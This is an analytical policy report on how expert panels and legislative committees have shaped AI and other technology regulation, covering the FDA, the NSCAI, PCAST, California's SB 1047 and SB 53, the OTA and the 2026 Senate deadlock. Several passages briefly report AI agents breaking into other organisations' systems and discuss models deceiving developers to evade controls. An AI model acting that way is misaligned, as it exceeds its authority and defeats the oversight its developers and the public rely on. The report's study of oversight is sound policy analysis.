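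The FDA's record suggests that advice has less effect when experts dispute how to measure a drug's benefit. RAPS lists ten drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2021 after a panel had voted against them. At least six went through accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that a drug will probably help patients. One was selinexor, a blood cancer drug. The panel voted 8–5 to wait for a larger trial, but the FDA approved the drug using earlier results and confidential early data from that trial. An AI panel would often face the same difficulty, because a high score on a hacking test is only an indirect sign of what criminals could do with the model.

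Safety measures for products already on sale are a closer parallel to oversight of a released AI model. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA went against 13 of 27 votes on such measures, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who followed drugs for longer, found only 3 disagreements in 26. The FDA may often have followed the advice late, though the samples are small and differ in other ways. A drug can stay on the market for decades, so a late warning still helps, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before it acts on the advice.

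Reactors and recombinant DNA resemble frontier AI more closely in one respect, because their panels had to judge dangers that nobody had yet observed. The reactor panel relied on engineering analysis, and the recombinant DNA committee assigned each type of experiment a level of containment in advance. But both had more time. Reactor designs change slowly, and the panel's 2.5-month review followed years of work by NRC staff. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the reactor panel's review alone.

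The law also helps drug and reactor panels by requiring a company to show, before it can go ahead, that its drug is safe and effective or that its reactor meets safety standards. If a panel says the evidence is too weak to judge, the agency has a reason to refuse. US law places no such general burden on AI developers, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not create one. An expert panel that reported it could not tell whether a model was safe would therefore give officials no legal reason to stop the release.

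## What expert panels on AI have changed in Washington and California

Congress enacted several ideas from the National Security Commission on AI, the first of four federal AI panels since 2018, but the other three have had little visible effect so far. California's expert group had a clearer effect. The governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked the group for advice. A year later he signed a law that closely followed part of what it recommended.

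### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in August 2018 to advise on how the United States could develop AI for national security. It was meant to make the country more competitive, not to supervise AI developers. The defence and commerce secretaries chose three of its 15 members, and leaders of congressional committees chose the other 12, which gave influential legislators a reason to read its work. The commission also made its advice easy to use. It drafted bill text for its recommendations and sent Congress several batches in time for the annual defence bill, instead of saving them all for its final report in March 2021.

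How many of the commission's recommendations Congress adopted depends on what one counts, because Congress often adopted only part of a recommendation or passed an idea that other people had also proposed. Some of the clearer examples are in the defence act for 2021, which let the defence secretary set up a steering committee on emerging technology and ordered a task force to plan a national AI research resource. The resource would give university researchers computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot version in January 2024. But researchers at Stanford had campaigned for the same idea, so the commission can take only part of the credit.

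The commission deserves even less credit for chip subsidies. Its final report, in March 2021, called for federal money to build American chip factories and a 40% tax credit for companies that invested in them, but senators had already introduced a bill with a 40% tax credit in June 2020. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the industry about $52 billion and a 25% tax credit.

Some of the commission's ideas reached the government through its members. Commissioner Jason Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 to work on technology and national security. The commission had urged the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The United States restricted its own exports in October 2022, and the other two countries followed in 2023. Matheny may well have helped, but American officials were already pressing the Dutch government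 to block such sales before the commission published its report.

One recommendation did concern the dangers of AI. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. In November 2024, more than three years later, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Because of the delay, and because the Pentagon had meanwhile made the principle part of its published nuclear policy, the commission's influence on the agreement is uncertain.

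Congress was less receptive when the commission asked for a lot of money or a new institution. It did not create the proposed Digital Service Academy, a university to train technologists for government. The commission also wanted federal funding for AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Representative Valerie Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress told the White House in February that this funding had totalled $3.3 billion over the past five years, about a tenth of the commission's target for 2026 alone.

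Several commissioners had a financial interest in the subject. The chair, Eric Schmidt, was Google's former chief executive and still advised its parent company during the commission's first year. Other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold or hoped to sell computing services to the government. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules.

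The commission advised spending more on AI, which suited these companies, and it proposed no licensing or compulsory testing for private developers. One would expect this from a captured panel, but also from any panel that Congress had asked to make the country more competitive, so one can't tell from the advice alone which explanation is right.

The commission met in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access to its records and meetings. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency and had to answer freedom-of-information requests. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden disagreed in June 2020, ruling that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied too, so the commission had to open its meetings and publish its papers. It did so until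 it disbanded, but it had already sent Congress recommendations prepared in private.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The defence act for 2021 also created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president. In April 2022 the Commerce Department appointed more than two dozen members, a more varied group than Schmidt's commission. James Manyika of Google was vice-chair and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a member, but the committee also included academics, a trade union official and the heads of non-profits.

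The committee's first annual report, in May 2023, proposed 24 actions, and it later published papers on subjects such as police use of facial recognition and public understanding of AI. The effects of this advice are hard to find. The closest match between the advice and later policy is a proposal that the government appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Five months after the report, Biden ordered each large federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and the Trump administration kept these posts.

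Even this match is doubtful, because the committee proposed a single official, while Biden's order created one in each agency. Trump had already ordered agencies in 2020 to name an official responsible for their use of AI, and senators had proposed a bill on chief AI officers in 2023. Even if Biden's staff read the committee's report, they may have taken the idea from somewhere else.

The advisory committee lacked some of the advantages of Schmidt's commission, which wrote text that legislators could insert into the defence bill Congress had to pass every year. The committee sent broad proposals to a White House that was already writing its own AI policy. Many of the 24 actions were also requests to fund or support work the government had already started, such as the Commerce Department's voluntary guidelines on managing AI risk, so it is hard to tell whether the advice made a difference.

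In January 2025 the committee prepared recommendations for the incoming Trump administration. It seems to have done little in public since. When the administration wanted a report on AI risk in October 2026, it asked PCAST, the president's science advisers, rather than the committee Congress had created to advise on AI.

### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. President Biden had ordered the board to advise on protecting power grids, transport and other essential services as they began to use AI. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders, researchers and elected officials. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies.

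Unusually, many of this board's members could act on its advice without waiting for the government, since the chief executives among them could introduce safety practices at their own companies. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that suggested what AI developers, cloud companies and the operators of essential services should each do. For example, it suggested that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders evaluate them. But the framework was voluntary, and companies did not have to report whether they had followed it. Some developers were already doing such tests, so it is unclear whether the board changed what any of them did.

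The AI board lasted nine months. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board was easier to abolish than the reactor safeguards committee, which an act of Congress had protected for decades, because it depended on an order that a new president could revoke.

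### PCAST and its report on AI risk

Trump re-established PCAST three days later but took 14 months to name its members. In her February 2026 letter, Foushee complained that she could find no recent public record of PCAST's work or membership, and that the administration's list of its scientific achievements in 2025 did not mention the council.

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the first 13 members. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su run the rival AI chip makers Nvidia and AMD. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and Michael Dell's company sells computers to data centres. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are from Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear and fusion energy companies that hope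 to supply electricity to data centres. The other members are the entrepreneurs David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam and the physicist John Martinis. David Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, co-chair the council.

Martinis is the only university scientist among them. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). Members from companies had usually been people such as heads of research, who were more likely to know the technical work in detail. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more appointments, so it could still add specialists.

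On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, asked PCAST to assess AI risk in three areas, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The first is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The second is biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. The third, "model control and accountability", presumably includes whether developers can keep their models from acting against instructions and who is responsible if they can't. To use PCAST's report, the task force would need it by about 12 February 2027, the deadline for its own work.

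The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (AIP, 2026) announced that PCAST was about to hold its first meeting. Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections on 3 November. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) reported that the White House called off the meeting three days later, and linked the decision to voters' hostility to AI. It also called the cancellation a delay, so the council itself has probably survived. But by early December the council had about ten weeks left to produce a report on three large subjects, which may be difficult.

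The members also have an interest in what the report concludes. Zuckerberg and Huang helped to bring about the Accord, so a finding that voluntary controls are too weak would reflect badly on their own work. Sacks opposes government approval of models. Fortune (2026) noted in March that Trump had left out both Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The council has no one from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. Leaving out the two companies avoids one conflict of interest, but the council would have to ask them for information about those incidents.

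PCAST can still bring in outside experts and staff to do the analysis, and previous councils relied on them heavily. If the council publishes its report, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the White House to respond to Congress within a year, which would make the report's effects easier to trace than those of most advice.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California went further than Washington because it had a bill ready to become law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.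 It also required yearly independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, and the largest fines were tied to the cost of training.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill chose which models to cover by their size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He said it might therefore give the public a false sense of security.

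Newsom also said that regulation should rest on better evidence, and he asked three academics to help provide it: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 the month before, arguing that it would harm universities and small companies, and Andreessen's firm had invested in her start-up. At least one of the governor's advisers therefore already agreed with his decision. Supporters of the bill might reasonably have expected the group to recommend very little.

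### The working group's report and SB 53

The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and issued its final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles for legislators and took no position on any bill. Its central idea was "trust but verify", meaning that because developers know the most about their models, a law should make them publish what they know and let others check it.

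The group found that AI companies had no common standard for disclosure and published little about important subjects, including where they got their training data, how they tested models before release, and what effects the models had afterwards. It recommended protecting employees who report dangers and giving outside researchers a "safe harbour", which is legal protection for testing a model in good faith. Researchers need this because companies' terms of service may forbid tests that reveal faults. The group also wanted a system for reporting harm after release, like those for medicines and aircraft, partly because existing regulators might be able to deal with the problems it revealed.

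Bommasani and colleagues also answered the common objection that legislators should wait for evidence of harm before regulating. They argued that evidence includes simulations, tests designed to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. Waiting also has a downside, because early decisions about a technology can be hard to reverse.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

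| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 requires | What SB 53 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model | Sources of training data; most effects after release |
| Support evaluation by outsiders, with a safe harbour | Large developers say how far outsiders took part in their assessments | Any duty to use outside evaluators; the safe harbour |
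| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against employees who report serious dangers; an anonymous channel at large developers | Contractors, and most employees whose work doesn't involve safety |
| Report harm after release | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the public can report them too | Most harm short of death, injury or catastrophe |
| Choose thresholds that fit the law's purpose, and update them | A state department reviews the definitions each year | Automatic updates, since the legislature must approve changes |

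Other California laws partly fill some of the gaps. A law passed in 2024 makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and others protect employees who report illegal conduct, whatever their job.

The loss of independent evaluation is more serious. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote in September. The law therefore makes companies publish their own assessments but doesn't require anyone to check them. It provides only part of the verification in the group's phrase "trust but verify", mainly through whistleblowers and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

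The incident rules are also narrow. A critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so the break-in would probably count only as deception, and OpenAI could dispute whether it met those conditions.

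Still, SB 53 does more than the Accord. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's promises enforceable, although the maximum fine is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Few other laws clearly cover internal use, and the working group's eight principles do not mention it, so the requirement probably came from elsewhere.

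SB 53 lacks the central rule of SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release an unreasonably dangerous model. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. A company can publish an alarming assessment of a model and still legally release it if the company's own framework allows this. The law gives the state better information about frontier developers but almost no authority to stop them.

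### Whether the panel caused the law

The drafting history shows that the group had some influence. In early 2025 SB 53 contained only two main ideas, both from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, and said he was following the group's recommendations. The law's opening section names the group and repeats several of its principles in similar words. Newsom also credited the report when he signed the bill.

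Wiener and Newsom both had reasons to exaggerate the group's influence, however. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had rejected his previous bill, so it made sense to present the new one as the idea of the governor's own experts. Newsom had faced criticism for the veto and could now show that his alternative had worked. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so Wiener did not need the group to think of them.

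Other events also favored state legislation. Sixteen AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so by 2025 a law could require something most leading developers already did. New York's legislature passed a similar bill five days before the California report came out. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Wiener added his new clauses eight days later, and may have been waiting for the report, that vote, or both.

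New York got most of the way to a law without a panel like California's. Its legislators had a different governor, but they were responding to the same companies and to Congress's failure to pass a law. This suggests that California would very probably have considered another frontier AI bill in 2025 even without its panel. Newsom had also said in his veto message that he would work with the legislature on the subject.

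It is less clear that Newsom would have signed SB 53 without the report. The group gave him public reasons to accept a disclosure law, and because Li had opposed SB 1047, her support for stronger transparency was harder to dismiss as a campaigner's view. SB 53 also met less industry opposition than SB 1047 had, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, but the bill's lighter duties alone could explain that.

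In his veto, the governor objected most clearly to rules based on a model's size, yet SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the penalties tied to it. His objection to the threshold was therefore probably not decisive, and he might have accepted a bill without the ban and penalties in 2024.

The best test of a panel's influence is what officials do when its advice is inconvenient. The group supported independent evaluation of frontier models, but industry groups disliked compulsory audits, and the final law does not require them. This suggests the report helped settle a compromise that was already fairly likely, and had less effect where companies strongly disagreed with it. The governor's correspondence with Wiener's office about the September changes would be better evidence, because it could show, for example, whether anyone used the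 report to argue for keeping the audits.

The compromise may not last, because the draft US Senate bill that would override state AI laws could replace SB 53 with federal rules. The group's influence would then depend on whether Congress copied its recommendations.

### AI committees in the states

Many other states have asked committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched online for such committees in all 50 states and found them in 31, of which only 18 had published a report. Some states had created a new body, while others had given the subject to an existing one. The count includes only committees set up by a legislature or governor, and it might have missed some with no clear presence on the web.

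They then compared the 18 states' reports with a catalogue of AI risks drawn from academic research. For nearly every part of the economy, the committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks. Their discussions of risks tended to be brief and general. A legislator could learn from such a report that AI may be unsafe, but not what a developer should test or disclose. California's working group, which concentrated on frontier models and had help from scholars at its leaders' institutions, was an exception in this respect.

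Migineishvili and colleagues also cite a study by Parinandi and colleagues, which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have contributed by teaching legislators about AI and giving them proposals to enact. But the finding is a correlation, and several other explanations would also fit it.

A state is more likely both to create an AI committee and to pass an AI law if its voters and politicians worry about AI, if it has a large technology industry, or if it has a full-time legislature with enough staff to write complicated bills. In these states the law might have passed without the committee. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the size of a legislature's staff or which party controls it, but political interest in AI is much harder to measure.

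A law can also come before the committee. Colorado passed a broad law on AI and consumer protection in May 2024, and its legislature then set up a task force to recommend changes to it. A comparison based only on whether a state had both a law and a committee would wrongly count Colorado as a success for committees.

States were also passing many more AI laws. They had enacted one by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to figures that Migineishvili and colleagues quote. So a state that created a committee in 2022, for example, had a good chance of passing an AI law soon afterwards, whatever the committee recommended.

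A better study would compare similar states before and after some of them created committees. It would also check whether the new laws contained proposals that first appeared in a committee's report. If the 13 states whose committees had published nothing passed consumer protection laws as often as the 18 with reports, the written advice probably mattered little, though a committee can also influence its members in private discussion. Consumer protection is also an easier subject for a state than frontier AI, because a legislature can ban a deceptive chatbot without knowing how to judge whether a new model could escape its developer's control.

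## Whether legislative committees can understand frontier AI and act on it

Congressional committees can question AI developers and write bills without relying on outside panels. They have studied AI closely since 2023 but have not produced a law on frontier models. Their members may not understand the technology well enough, or they may understand it but disagree about what to do. More technical advisers would improve their understanding but do little to resolve disagreements over policy.

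A legislator also needs less expertise than a safety inspector. Congress has regulated aircraft for decades, though few of its members could certify one. An inspector judging whether a particular model is safe has to test it and interpret the results. A committee writing a law that gives an agency this job needs to know what can go wrong, roughly how well tests can detect it, and which decisions developers make before a release.

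### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when many legislators felt they depended on the executive branch's experts to judge expensive projects such as a supersonic airliner. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised the OTA. In its last years, the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million.

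A study usually began when a committee's chair requested it and the board approved it. The staff then recruited a panel of outside experts and interested groups, held workshops, commissioned papers and sent drafts to dozens of reviewers. A major study could take two years. The final report set out several possible policies and their likely effects without recommending one, so members of either party could use it. In 1983, the office found little evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. Trade unions had campaigned for the ban, so the report was probably only one cause.

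Republicans closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after winning control of both chambers, to show that they could cut Congress's own spending. They argued that other agencies did similar work and that the office's reports often arrived too late to inform votes. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because its studies in the 1980s had cast doubt on whether President Reagan's missile defences would work. The 1972 law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it just by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

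The complaint about speed would be more serious for AI, since a two-year study of one model would probably be out of date by the time it was published. An office like the OTA would be more useful on questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a shutdown mechanism can work or how far to trust a developer's tests of its own models.

### The Government Accountability Office and congressional staff

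The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has taken over part of this work. It did its first technology assessment in 2002, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which soon had more than 100 staff. The team publishes two-page explainers as well as long studies, which partly addresses the complaint about speed. A review that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration in 2019 advised strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service rather than reviving the OTA. But the GAO's team has no equivalent of the OTA's board, which gave legislators from both parties a stake in the OTA's studies.

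The team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published several assessments of generative AI since 2024. In April 2025 it reported that these models use a lot of energy and water, but that companies generally weren't disclosing the details. The auditors knew what to ask but could not make the companies answer, because the GAO has a broad right to see federal agencies' records but usually no right to see a private company's. It could therefore find out how well the Commerce Department's testing centre examines models, but much less about how OpenAI examines them.

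A few members know the subject well. Representative Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and Representative Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science. Most others depend on their staff. House committees have fewer staff than they once did because the Republicans who closed the OTA also cut committee staff by about a third. Outside organisations now pay some technically trained fellows to work in congressional offices.

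### Divided committees, subpoenas and hearings

No committee in Congress is in charge of AI as a whole. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles technology in general, the Judiciary Committee copyright and much of liability law, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees national security. The House divides the subject in a similar way. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes rival bills that would give the main role to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Committee chairs have a stake in that choice because it partly determines which committees will supervise the work. Representative Lori Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because oversight there would be "out in the open where the public can see it".

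This division makes it easier to investigate AI companies and harder to legislate. If one chair doesn't want to question a company, another can. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a 2 December hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents, involved two subcommittees, one for cybersecurity and one for energy policy and regulation. But a broad bill may need approval from several committees, any of which can delay it.

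A committee that is willing to use a subpoena can learn a great deal about a private company, but enforcing the subpoena can take months. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee ordered Backpage, a classified advertising website, to hand over records of how it screened for sex trafficking. The chief executive refused, the Senate voted 96–0 to enforce the subpoena in court, and in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered Backpage to comply. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. The company closed its US adult section as the report came out, and in 2018 Congress passed a law against websites that facilitate sex trafficking.

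However, a committee that understands an industry doesn't always get a law passed. A House subcommittee investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google for 16 months in 2019 and 2020 and collected nearly 1.3 million documents, including emails in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram to neutralise a potential competitor. The subcommittee proposed sweeping changes to competition law, but Congress enacted almost none of them.

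Both investigations also needed a chair who wanted them. On many committees the chair decides whether to issue a subpoena, so a company is less likely to face one when the majority party shares its views. In September 2026, Trump and House Republican leaders opposed AI regulation. This made an aggressive Republican investigation less likely, though some committee chairs might have pursued one anyway.

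Public hearings are easier to arrange but are a poor way to learn technical details. Members usually get about five minutes each, and companies tend to send executives who have practised their answers. Outside experts can help. Miriam Vogel, who had chaired the National AI Advisory Committee, told a House panel in September 2026 that AI needs governance throughout its lifecycle (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). She cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises. Legislators can learn from such testimony what to worry about, but they would need a company's own records to know whether its models behave that way.

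### The Insight Forums and the House task force

The Senate's largest attempt to learn about AI took place outside its committees. Between September and December 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed AI Insight Forums with more than 150 guests. The first included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, along with researchers, civil rights advocates and trade unionists. Later forums covered subjects such as copyright, elections, national security and the risk of catastrophe.

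The private format may have helped senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it also kept the public from comparing what executives told senators with what they said elsewhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors, and Senator Josh Hawley stayed away from the first forum. Schumer said that every guest there raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. But people who wanted a licensing agency and people who wanted only voluntary standards could both say yes to that question.

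Schumer's group published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. It endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, the figure the National Security Commission on AI had proposed in 2021. On regulation, the group mostly asked the existing committees to consider ideas such as rules that would depend on a model's capabilities. The forums had informed many senators, but they left the committees to settle the disagreements.

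In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including one that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The committee also approved a bill on AI innovation and accountability from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The House appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024, led by Obernolte and Lieu. It consulted more than 100 experts and published a report that December with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, on subjects including farming, health care, energy and intellectual property. The task force preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, and it saw little evidence so far for restricting models whose weights anyone can download. The report had no chapter on losing control of a frontier model, and the task force had no power to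 send a bill to the House.

Still, the task force may have had a lasting effect on its members. Obernolte later wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, and Lieu proposed a bill to require shutdown mechanisms. But Obernolte and Lieu had both studied computing long before 2024, so they might have written these bills without the task force. The FRONTIER Act also faces a dispute that expertise can't settle. According to Roll Call, it would override state laws on AI development for three years, which has made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

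### Why the Senate stalled in September 2026

Two years later the Senate seemed close to acting. On 10 September 2026, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Thune, now the majority leader, was negotiating it with Klobuchar and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that by the next day the talks were in trouble over how far the bill should go.

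Thune said on 15 September that he didn't know whether the bill would "get any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day, even though the summer's hacking incidents and the companies' warnings were in the news. Trump was calling those warnings a "hoax". In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson said developers "can self-police", while some Democrats asked him to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

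With so little time left, some senators tried a shortcut called unanimous consent. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a contested bill, and the process can take most of a week. Neither party had 60 seats. Under unanimous consent, a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill at once, without debate or a recorded vote, and it passes unless somebody objects. The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills this way. It used unanimous consent in February 2025 to pass the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored to combat intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. The act became law that May.

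Senator John Kennedy tried first, on 16 September, with a bill to require shutdown mechanisms that the companies, not the government, would have controlled. He had said that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and he asked whether doctors would need a shutdown switch for software that analyses prescriptions (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

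Paul's question was partly technical, and an office like the OTA could have helped answer it by working out which systems need a switch and where it would have to be. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay. Both had a point, because Congress had already held nine forums and commissioned a task force report, but neither the forums nor the report had produced a definition that would have satisfied Paul.

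Senator Mark Warner tried next, on 29 September, a few hours before the White House published the Accord. He asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, and Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal law that also dealt with the growing number of state AI laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

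The complaint about haste was partly reasonable, because Warner's bill was too new to have a number and no committee had amended or voted on it. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have done so, and his own negotiations were also private. The argument about China doesn't explain his objection very well either, since his draft would also let the government block a model. He and Warner disagreed mainly about who should hold that power, how a company could challenge it, and what would happen to state laws.

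An objection to unanimous consent means only that at least one senator doesn't want this text to pass now without debate. It doesn't defeat the bill permanently or show how the other 99 would have voted. A sponsor may expect the objection and make the request to draw attention. Warner told the Senate that he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing, but people who agree on that may still vote against his bill. The next day Cruz used the same power against a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). In the same week, two of Warner's less controversial bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, were on their way to the House, according to Belmore's *Warner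 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

The failure of the ordinary process is better evidence that the Senate was stuck. Thune could have scheduled a debate, and Cruz could have called a committee vote. Instead, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure that seemed likely to pass by then was a weak one on electricity costs.

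Political disagreement explains more of this than ignorance does. The negotiators had worked on AI legislation for at least two years and had a detailed draft. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and would not give up state laws in return for a weak federal standard. Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted the industry to write rules first, some of which Congress might then put into law. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found members divided within each party as well as between them. More briefings might have narrowed these differences, but the senators also disagreed about federal power, and Republicans knew that the president opposed a law.

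Cruz said that any committee vote would now have to wait until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January 2027. None of the frontier AI bills had become law by early December. Any that haven't become law when the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. California's legislature, by contrast, passed a frontier AI law a year after the governor vetoed its first bill.

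### The UK Parliament

Select committees in the UK House of Commons investigate the government's work and any subject related to it. They can call witnesses and demand papers, but they have little power to punish anyone who refuses, and the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2018, Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to testify to one committee. MPs formally admonished him, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who lives outside the UK, also refused several invitations from the committee that year. But it did make an American businessman who was visiting the UK hand over internal Facebook documents, which it then published.

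Parliament also has a small technical office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. It opened in 1989, inspired partly by the OTA, and still writes short briefings. Committees can also appoint specialist advisers for particular inquiries.

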